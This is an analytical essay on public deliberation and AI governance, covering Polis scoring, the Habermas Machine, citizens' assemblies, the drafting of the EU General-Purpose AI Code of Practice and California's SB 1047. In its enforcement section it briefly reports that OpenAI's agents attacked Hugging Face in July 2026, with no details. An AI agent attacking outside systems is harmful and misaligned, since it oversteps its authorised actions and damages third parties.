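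The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, had asked a narrower question in the United States that June: which risks from AI matter most? Citizens Foundation (2023), which runs the voting tool, reports that 1,000 demographically representative Americans took part over two weeks. The tool, All Our Ideas, asked them to choose between two statements at a time, so they could not call everything very important. Participants contributed 44 of the final 136 statements.

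The main findings of the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) were that people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, feared overreliance on technology nobody understands, and worried about misuse. CIP recommended, among other things, that developers monitor the effects of their models after release and test for overreliance. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", and it published a response, according to a speech on record at PDIS, a digital office of the Taiwanese government. But the exercise was mostly a poll, since only six participants went on to discuss the results with OpenAI.

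The Swiss assembly was closer to full deliberation. Its 40 members met over two weekends in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term public funding for research, help for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans. They addressed some proposals to politicians and others to society at large. In a closing message, they said AI should not make decisions in people's place and asked for limits on how far AI systems can act by themselves. The organisers hoped politicians would take up the proposals but could not require them to.

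### Polis: finding agreement between groups

Software can look for common ground among far more people than a meeting could hold. On Polis, an open-source website, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to each other, which keeps arguments from turning into quarrels. The software then groups people who vote alike. According to a speech transcript on SayIt, CIP's first assembly on AI used Polis for a question on which opinion was polarized.

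To find statements that appeal across groups, Polis scores each statement by taking each group's number of agreements plus one, dividing it by the group's number of votes on the statement plus two, and multiplying the results for all groups together.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10/12 × 10/12 | 0.69 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 | 0.44 |
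| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7/12 × 7/12 | 0.34 |
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 11/12 × 3/12 | 0.23 |

The last two statements each have twelve supporters, but the one with even support across both groups scores higher because a low number in either group lowers the product. The added one and two stop a statement from winning on very few votes. Without them, the second statement would score a perfect 1 and beat the first, even though only two people had voted on it.

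The formula ignores the size of the groups. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. A statement supported by 810 people in A and 20 in B scores 0.19. A statement supported by 450 in A and 50 in B scores 0.25, so it ranks higher despite having 330 fewer supporters. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also gives power to any bloc that can get the software to treat it as a group. A few hundred employees or activists who voted together could give a low score to a statement that nearly everyone else liked. Susskind warned of a similar danger in groups that insist on unanimity.

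Votes on short statements also leave out people's reasons. Polis would have recorded that the campaign groups and the drafters of SB 1047 agreed on outside audits, but not that they had different dangers in mind. A record of that agreement is a useful start for a negotiator, but someone would still have to ask what each side wanted the audits to check.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process intended to turn agreement into policy. The process ranks statements by how well they draw agreement across different groups, then uses GPT-4 to draft clauses from the points of consensus. Experts and members of the public revise the draft before a final vote.

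### The Habermas Machine: drafting a common statement

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in *Science* with a system that writes the common ground itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding by talking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

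1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and shows the group one or more of the best candidates.
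5. The members rank the statements they see and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which the members rank in turn.
6. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The fourth step uses a form of ranked-choice voting called the Schulze method, in which a candidate that beats every other one head to head always wins. Suppose the system predicts these rankings of three statements about frontier AI for a group of five:

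| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ban | Tests | No rules |
| 2 | No rules | Tests | Ban |
| 1 | Tests | Ban | No rules |

Tests win because three of the five prefer them to a ban and three prefer them to no rules. If only first choices counted, tests would come last with one vote, and the ban and the absence of rules would tie with two each. Experiments that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success.

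The studies involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Group members compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes, preferred the machine's just over 56 percent of the time, a modest lead given that 50 percent would mean no preference. The researchers had picked each human mediator at random from the group's own participants, so the result does not show that people would prefer the machine's statements to a professional mediator's.

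Groups ended up less divided than they began, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average. On an evenly split question, that is equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, and groups moved in the same direction on some topics but not all. This evidence is helpful, but it comes from the team that built the system, at a company that would have to follow frontier AI rules.

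The machine at first represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after receiving the critiques. Whether that is a fault depends on what the group wants. Designers can change how the system counts the simulated votes. Someone still has to choose the method, but the choice is easier to see than it would be with a human mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a similar criticism by the scholar Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data and the method of combining opinions build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Another critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus.

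A more practical weakness for AI policy is that the machine does not teach participants about the subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who already know the subject. If five people wrongly believed that a developer could recall an open-weight model, the machine might produce a statement that they all liked but no law could put into effect. An organiser would therefore have to brief people first, as a citizens' assembly does.

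People are also less willing to join a deliberation, and expect lower quality from it, when told that AI rather than a human would run it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that too much automation would remove part of the purpose of assemblies, which also give people practice in citizenship. This loss matters less for a mediator who only needs a draft that rival parties can edit. There, the AI does much the same job as the facilitator in Susskind's guide who carries a single text from party to party.

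*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which maps a disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which condenses it into one statement. Both require participants to read and write, so their attention limits how long a discussion can last. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours such tools but acknowledges that the evidence for them comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that they work reliably elsewhere.

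### Who frames the question, and how bland is the answer?

Organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the question. CIP's vote offers some reassurance, because participants wrote all five of the most popular statements. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 330. But statements that participants add late usually get fewer votes, so they are more likely to score very high by luck.

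Citizens who have full control over the agenda may leave out the risks that frontier AI rules are meant to address. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the five issues the assembly chose was specifically about that danger. An organiser who wants citizens' views on frontier AI rules will probably have to ask about them directly. None of the British, American or Swiss exercises made participants choose between a pause, a licence and compulsory tests.

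Very specific poll questions can go out of date. The Stanford poll of October 2025 took its proposals from a Colorado law that had not yet come into force. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the state has since replaced the law after criticism from industry. Participants' views on consumer notices may still be useful to other states.

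Critics also suspect that citizens agree only because their recommendations are vague. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that agreement in deliberative bodies is typically high. One test of a recommendation is whether any organised party would fight it. Few people would oppose the Swiss assembly's wish to promote human interaction, but its proposal for a federal AI office is more meaningful because the office would cost money and take powers from someone.

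Questions about trade-offs tend to produce more useful answers. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the user had to give final approval. Someone designing a rule can use that answer to choose a safeguard that would make people more willing to accept agents. Asking people whether they would accept a six-month delay in return for outside tests would produce similarly useful answers about frontier models.

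### Getting developers and governments to act

Agreement among citizens does not reconcile their views with those of the companies and officials who would have to act. The usual remedy is to involve those parties from the start. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the forum on agents, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run. The lab's parent body, the Freeman Spogli Institute, says more companies were due to join the next forum. But companies that sponsor a forum also influence its subject. The forum on agents was about how products should behave, and its main findings do not address whether a government should be able to block them.

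Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Hoover Institution and the Stanford lab held in December 2025. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act seven months later, but his remarks at the event don't show that public deliberation had affected his views. In Europe, about 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, which covered AI among other topics. The Commission committed to very little in response, saying that the recommendations will inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

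There are cases in which public input does seem to have changed something:

- In 2025 the British education department asked for pupils' views on generative AI, and more than 1,000 took part in classroom discussions. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says this changed the government's standards for AI in schools. His organisation worked on the project, so he is not a neutral witness.
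- OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a secondary source, says the answers informed changes to the company's Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants from its models.
- In 2023 Anthropic and CIP used Polis to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them and later added one, on disability rights, to the constitution that guides its Claude models.

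Two of the three exercises involved little or no discussion between participants. All three concerned how AI should behave or how schools should use it, issues on which a company or ministry can concede without giving up much. None limited what a developer may train or release.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore notes that a small internal team, with a few outside experts and Claude itself, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. She advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten experiments in public input, and she says it never grew to anything near the company's reach. She proposes a worldwide consultation through chatbots, followed by online deliberation and then by citizens' assemblies in every country. The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human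 Rights, which no court enforces, though governments that ignore it damage their reputations. The Declaration took decades to gain that influence, whereas Amodei and Lifland are arguing over delays of months and years.

Financial incentives might get developers to act on public deliberation faster. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans serve two-year terms on a council that approves three constitutions for AI models. Developers could ignore the council's choice, but they would lose access to federal contracts. Members would first get three months of training, partly from materials compiled by industry experts, which again raises the problem of who frames the question. A constitution also governs a model's behavior only after its developer has decided to build it. To influence that decision, the council would need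 a say over other contract terms, such as a requirement for outside tests before release.

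## Drafting the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In 2024 and 2025 the European Union invited outsiders to help write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the guidance that developers would use to comply with the law. About 1,000 participants, including AI companies, campaigners, academics and authors' groups, could comment on three drafts. This offered them more influence than a citizens' assembly, whose recommendations developers can ignore.

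The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting, apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong in this group, the same threshold that Anthropic later proposed for the United States. The Act doesn't specify exactly which dangers to test for or when outsiders should do the testing.

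### The mandate and the timetable

Article 56 of the Act leaves such details to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must ensure that the Code covers at least the duties in the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that the AI Office "may" encourage stakeholders to take part, so it was not obliged to consult as widely as it did. The Article also gives the parties different roles, since the AI Office may invite developers to participate in the drafting, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process".

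According to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office opened a consultation and a call for participants on July 30, 2024, and nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session two months later. They could follow four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk (how to assess it, how to reduce it technically, and how companies should govern it).

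Thirteen independent experts led the groups and wrote the text. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the three groups on systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. (California's governor also turned to independent experts at about this time, but they wrote advice for legislators, not rules.)

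| Stage | Date | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | July 30, 2024 | 427 by September |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 354 in two weeks |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | Nearly four weeks, over the holidays |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Nearly three weeks |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | None |

The final text was due on May 2 and came ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties for developers began to apply. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports that technology businesses had meanwhile pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, and that the Commission refused.

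### How the chairs gathered and answered comments

Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend online working group meetings. At the meetings on the first draft, they could also ask the chairs questions and answer polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

The meetings were less open than this suggests. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, describes them based on interviews with insiders. Participants typed questions into an app and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants had no chat and could not unmute themselves. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion.

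Participants also saw little of each other's input. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never got one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. The Commission had promised everyone the minutes of its separate workshops for developers, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said these had not arrived.

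The chairs explained many of their changes in notes in the second draft, which summarize the objections to a clause and how the chairs responded. One clause in the first draft would have required the safety report that a company sends to the AI Office to match the one it used for its own decision. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into risks before staff could start it. The chairs removed the requirement and met the interest behind it by asking companies to give their reasons for releasing the model.

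The notes don't name the objectors. This protects people who speak candidly, as Susskind's confidential interviews do, but it also means readers can't tell whether an objection came from one company or ten. The chairs published the second draft only three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first, which left them about 17 submissions to get through a day. They warned that they might not have got to passages that hadn't changed, so a participant whose suggestion was missing from the new draft could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it.

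### Who could block the Code

No participant had a formal veto. The AI Office and the AI Board had to judge whether the finished Code was adequate, and the Commission later told a member of the European Parliament that it could only assess the Code as a whole, not amend it. If so, the chairs had a strong position, because officials who disliked one clause would have had to accept it or reject the whole Code after nine months of work.

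Companies had a different kind of veto. The Code is voluntary, so it would have achieved little if the leading developers had refused to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Suppose that following the Code would cost a company €10 million a year, and proving compliance in its own way €14 million. The chairs could add requirements costing up to €4 million a year before refusing became cheaper for the company. The company therefore has a reason to understate this margin, which the chairs cannot easily check. While the chairs were still drafting, Meta and Google both cast doubt on whether they would sign.

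If the process had failed, Article 56 would have let the Commission write binding common rules itself. This should have encouraged companies to agree, but failure would also have strengthened their case for a delay. The American government also opposed the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that its mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter against it.

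Campaigners and authors had a weaker fallback because the Code could go ahead without them. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others thought their presence lent legitimacy to a bad process but stayed because they feared the minimum standards would fall further if they left.

### Outside assessment of models

Independent assessment was one of the most popular practices among the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have companies "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The chairs did not define "sufficient". They asked participants when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would be qualified to do it.

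Developers replied that the assessment industry was too immature for a strict mandate, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the clause might become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted outside testing before release to be compulsory, and some wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The developers probably wanted control over their launch dates and lower costs. Supporters of compulsory testing presumably did not want to rely on a company's word about its own model.

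The second draft separated the assessment from the decision to release. A developer would need an outside assessor for a particular risk in either of two cases:

- It could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified outside assessors could do the assessment itself and explain why. Otherwise, the outside assessors' findings would go into a report due when the model was released. The developer could release the model against the assessors' advice, as long as it recorded its disagreement.

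This largely addressed the developers' concern about pre-approval and still gave the AI Office some independent evidence. It would also have favoured companies behind the leader, because the first developer to reach a new level of capability would have needed an outside assessor, while a rival with a similar model six months later might not have.

The exemption for a failed search depends on whether enough competent assessors exist, a factual question that Narayanan and colleagues found also underlies American proposals. The rule itself partly determines how many there are, since few people will start an assessment business unless they expect customers. The think tank interface therefore wanted third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer had searched for four weeks and found no one. It argued that this would give new assessors enough certainty to enter the market.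 It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors so that developers could trust them with sensitive information.

The third draft required outside assessment before release, except for models that were sufficiently safe. But the chairs dropped all the Code's key performance indicators (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In the second draft, these had included giving assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request and letting them publish their findings after 60 days' notice. Without such figures, an official has to argue about whether access was adequate instead of checking whether a deadline was met.

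According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the final Code, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless it is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its step-by-step reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

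Supporters of testing gained a default rule and much more specific rights of access, though interface had wanted only one of the two exemptions. Developers kept the power to release their models. The remaining weakness is that the developer also searches for the evaluators and makes the first judgement about whether its model is comparably safe. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but may only learn of it when the model is about to go on sale.

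### The list of systemic risks

Every signatory must examine the systemic risks on the list. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a large effect on the EU, for instance on public safety or fundamental rights. To support their positions, companies stressed the definition's limit to high-impact capabilities, while rights groups stressed its mention of fundamental rights.

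| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | Not named separately | Not named separately |
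| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Named | Named | Optional | Not named separately |

The second draft added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included threats to privacy, infrastructure and the environment. Companies could then ask the chairs to move a risk into this category, which was easier than asking them to delete it. Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved there, in papers they sent to EU governments. Corporate Europe Observatory infers from their identical wording that the two had coordinated.

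The companies said they objected because the Code went beyond the AI Act. They may also have wanted to avoid responsibility for what happens after a sale, since a model's developer has limited control over how a bank or an employer uses it. In an open letter, civil society groups protested against leaving the assessment to the companies that build products on the models. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that bias in the training data is already part of the model by the time those companies get it.

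The two interests were partly compatible. The Code could have required developers to test their models for bias and pass on the results, and left banks and employers to check their own uses.

The third draft required companies to examine the risk of discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that companies would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission in protest.

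The companies got what they asked for, but this does not prove that lobbying was the reason. The chairs may have accepted the legal argument on its merits. Even a fairly weak model can reject job applicants unfairly, so discrimination is hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that even the third draft exceeded developers' obligations under the Act.

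According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the final Code requires companies to pay particular attention to four categories of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could therefore still identify discrimination as a systemic risk, but it does not have to assume so from the start.

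The list of risks included nearly everything that people worried about catastrophe wanted, but not the item rights groups cared about most. The chairs also merged automated AI research into another item. They might have been more reluctant to do so in 2026, when Amodei and Lifland both treated such research as a main reason to slow down.

### What authors wanted

Neither clause addressed the main demand of authors and publishers, which was a title-by-title list of the works developers had used for training. Without this list, an author cannot file a complaint or check whether a company has respected a refusal to allow training.

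Companies resisted hardest on copyright. An insider at an AI governance non-profit said the industry's resistance on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft gave companies much of what they wanted. Earlier drafts would have required them to investigate the copyright status of third-party datasets, but this one required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

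If companies cared more about copyright than about outside testing, they could have accepted testing in exchange for weaker copyright commitments. The results look a little like such a trade, but there is no evidence that the chairs arranged one. It would also have been an odd trade, because authors would have given up their demand, with nothing in return, so that people worried about dangerous models could keep theirs.

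### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 initial signatories on August 1, 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies no longer listed were not major developers.

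The European Commission (2025) promised the Code's signatories simpler compliance and said it would focus enforcement on whether they kept to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

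Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it had already called the text "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in Europe. Either the concessions in the third draft and the final text were not enough, or Meta had other reasons. Because it publishes open-weight models, it would also find some duties harder to carry out than its rivals would.

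The final Code has three separate chapters, so a company can sign one without the others. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. The Commission says xAI must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Letting companies sign chapters separately probably gained xAI's signature on the safety chapter, but it also meant that one chapter could not be used to secure agreement to another. If companies had had to sign the whole Code or none of it, xAI would have had to weigh the benefits of the safety chapter against the copyright rules, and might have accepted both or neither.

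### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so the €15 million matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 percent of it.

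The staff is small for such large powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Most experts in Ojanen and colleagues' Policy Delphi had considered the regulators' resources important.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office now expects each company to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

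This shows that the AI Office has started to use its powers, but not yet that the Code has made any model safer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, almost a year after OpenAI signed the Code and three weeks before enforcement began. OpenAI had already promised to examine the risk of loss of control. The published versions of companies' safety reports would be better evidence, particularly if they showed how often developers used the two exemptions from outside assessment.

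There is also a dispute about whether the Code is weaker than the law. The AI Act requires developers to keep information on their models' energy use up to date, but the Code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. After a member of the European Parliament complained, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked the Commission to justify its claim that it can only accept or reject the Code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026).

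### Did the developers have privileged access?

The chairs met developers in dedicated workshops for each round of drafting. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and smaller businesses, could not attend. Nearly half the companies reportedly invited were American. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the chairs then told them that only minor changes were still possible.

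Developers felt outnumbered, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed them. This was true in the plenary, but participants did not vote on the text, so an hour with the drafters probably gave more influence than a majority in an online meeting.

The Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that developers were the Code's main addressees and that the workshops were additional to the plenary. The wording of Article 56 of the AI Act gives this some support. The chairs wrote that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible but had to work quickly. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

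Private meetings are acceptable, and Susskind recommends them, but a mediator should hold them with every party. The chairs met privately with one side throughout and with the other only at the end, when it was too late for a rights group to suggest an alternative to moving discrimination off the list. Because the minutes were missing, opponents also could not answer arguments they had never seen.

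Access to the drafting process may have become more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on June 30 that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process. Other participants had sent their last written comments in March. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The Council had also objected to the rush in a private complaint to the Commission.

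A separate complaint concerned the industry ties of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a partnership award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to a company that works closely with several large developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarized written comments, which would have given them some influence over what the chairs read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. The Commission had not responded to their criticism by then, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code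 of Conduct* (2025).

The charge of unequal access is therefore well supported, although much of the detail comes from campaigners and anonymous insiders. It is less certain how much that access affected the text. Developers also had this access when they opposed compulsory outside assessment, yet that clause became more specific between the second draft and the final version. They were more successful on discrimination and copyright, where they could also argue that the Code went beyond existing law. They could also exert pressure through EU governments and the American government, and by threatening not to sign.

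### A decision with some negotiation inside it

Formally, the Code was a decision after consultation, the weakest sense of reconciliation. The chairs wrote the text, and nobody else voted on its clauses. Susskind's test of consensus would have required the chairs to ask each group whether it could live with the result, but no group had to say. Reporters Without Borders showed that it could not by leaving the process, and Meta did so by refusing to sign.

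For the developers, the drafting process was closer to a negotiation, because they could refuse to sign, knew that the chairs needed their signatures, and could explain in private meetings what they would accept. The resulting compromise on outside assessment gave supporters of testing an independent check without giving assessors the power over launches that developers feared. Most of the leading Western developers then signed a text that committed them to more than they had wanted.

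Rights groups and authors were not signatories, so they could not gain influence by threatening not to sign. The chairs could improve the Code for them only by persuading companies to accept more, and had less reason to try once a company threatened to leave. A civil society workshop before the first draft would have helped, but companies would still have had more influence unless the AI Board had also refused to approve a Code that the main groups affected by AI could not accept.

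The same imbalance continues now that the Code is in use. Its signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Much of the Code depends on phrases such as "reasonable efforts", so whoever takes part in the task force's discussions can still influence what the Code requires.

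## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI, and California's legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Between the two decisions, a group of academics advised Newsom on what such a law should contain. They had less control over the text than the chairs of the EU Code did, because Wiener wrote the bill.

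### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that it also covered modified versions if the changes cost at least $10 million. Each developer would have had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", a plan for preventing mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, and similar harms. Developers would also have had to maintain the ability to shut down the models they controlled, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and, from 2026, get an independent audit every year. Under the California Legislature's text, the state's Attorney General could see the full audit report.

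Under SB 1047, a court could hold a developer liable after a catastrophe if the developer had not taken reasonable care. The Attorney General could also sue before any harm had occurred, for example because a developer's precautions were inadequate. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and made it one of its central objections to the bill.

### Who objected, and to what

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of China, and that the bill would drive talent out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. If so, Wiener could not have won OpenAI's support by amending the bill, because OpenAI wanted a federal framework, which a state senator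 cannot enact.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also preferred federal action and called the bill premature. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their own concerns, and ThePrint reports that Meta thought the bill would make California a bad place to develop and release AI. Several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. After Wiener amended it in August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

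Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. Open-weight developers could have complied with the shutdown rule, because it covered only models under the developer's control. But the duty of care extended to modified versions, so a developer might still have been held responsible for changes that a stranger made.

Academics disagreed about SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, supported it, while Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued publicly that it would harm universities and open-source developers. Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

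### Anthropic's "support if amended" letter

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature the letter that would have been most useful to a negotiator. The company opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made every change it listed, and it gave its reasons. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core": developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. These were its main requests:

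| Request | Anthropic's reason | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only over a missing or ignored plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Nobody yet knew which precautions worked | Partly adopted, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |
| After a catastrophe, let the quality of the plan count in deciding liability | Developers would have a reason to write effective plans | Adopted |
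| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | It would have broad, vague powers and no experience of building frontier models | Partly adopted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud-computing firms | Federal rules already required them | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Staff might leak trade secrets, and the rules would reach thousands of other firms | Not adopted |
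| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | A short deadline would distract the people dealing with it | Not adopted |

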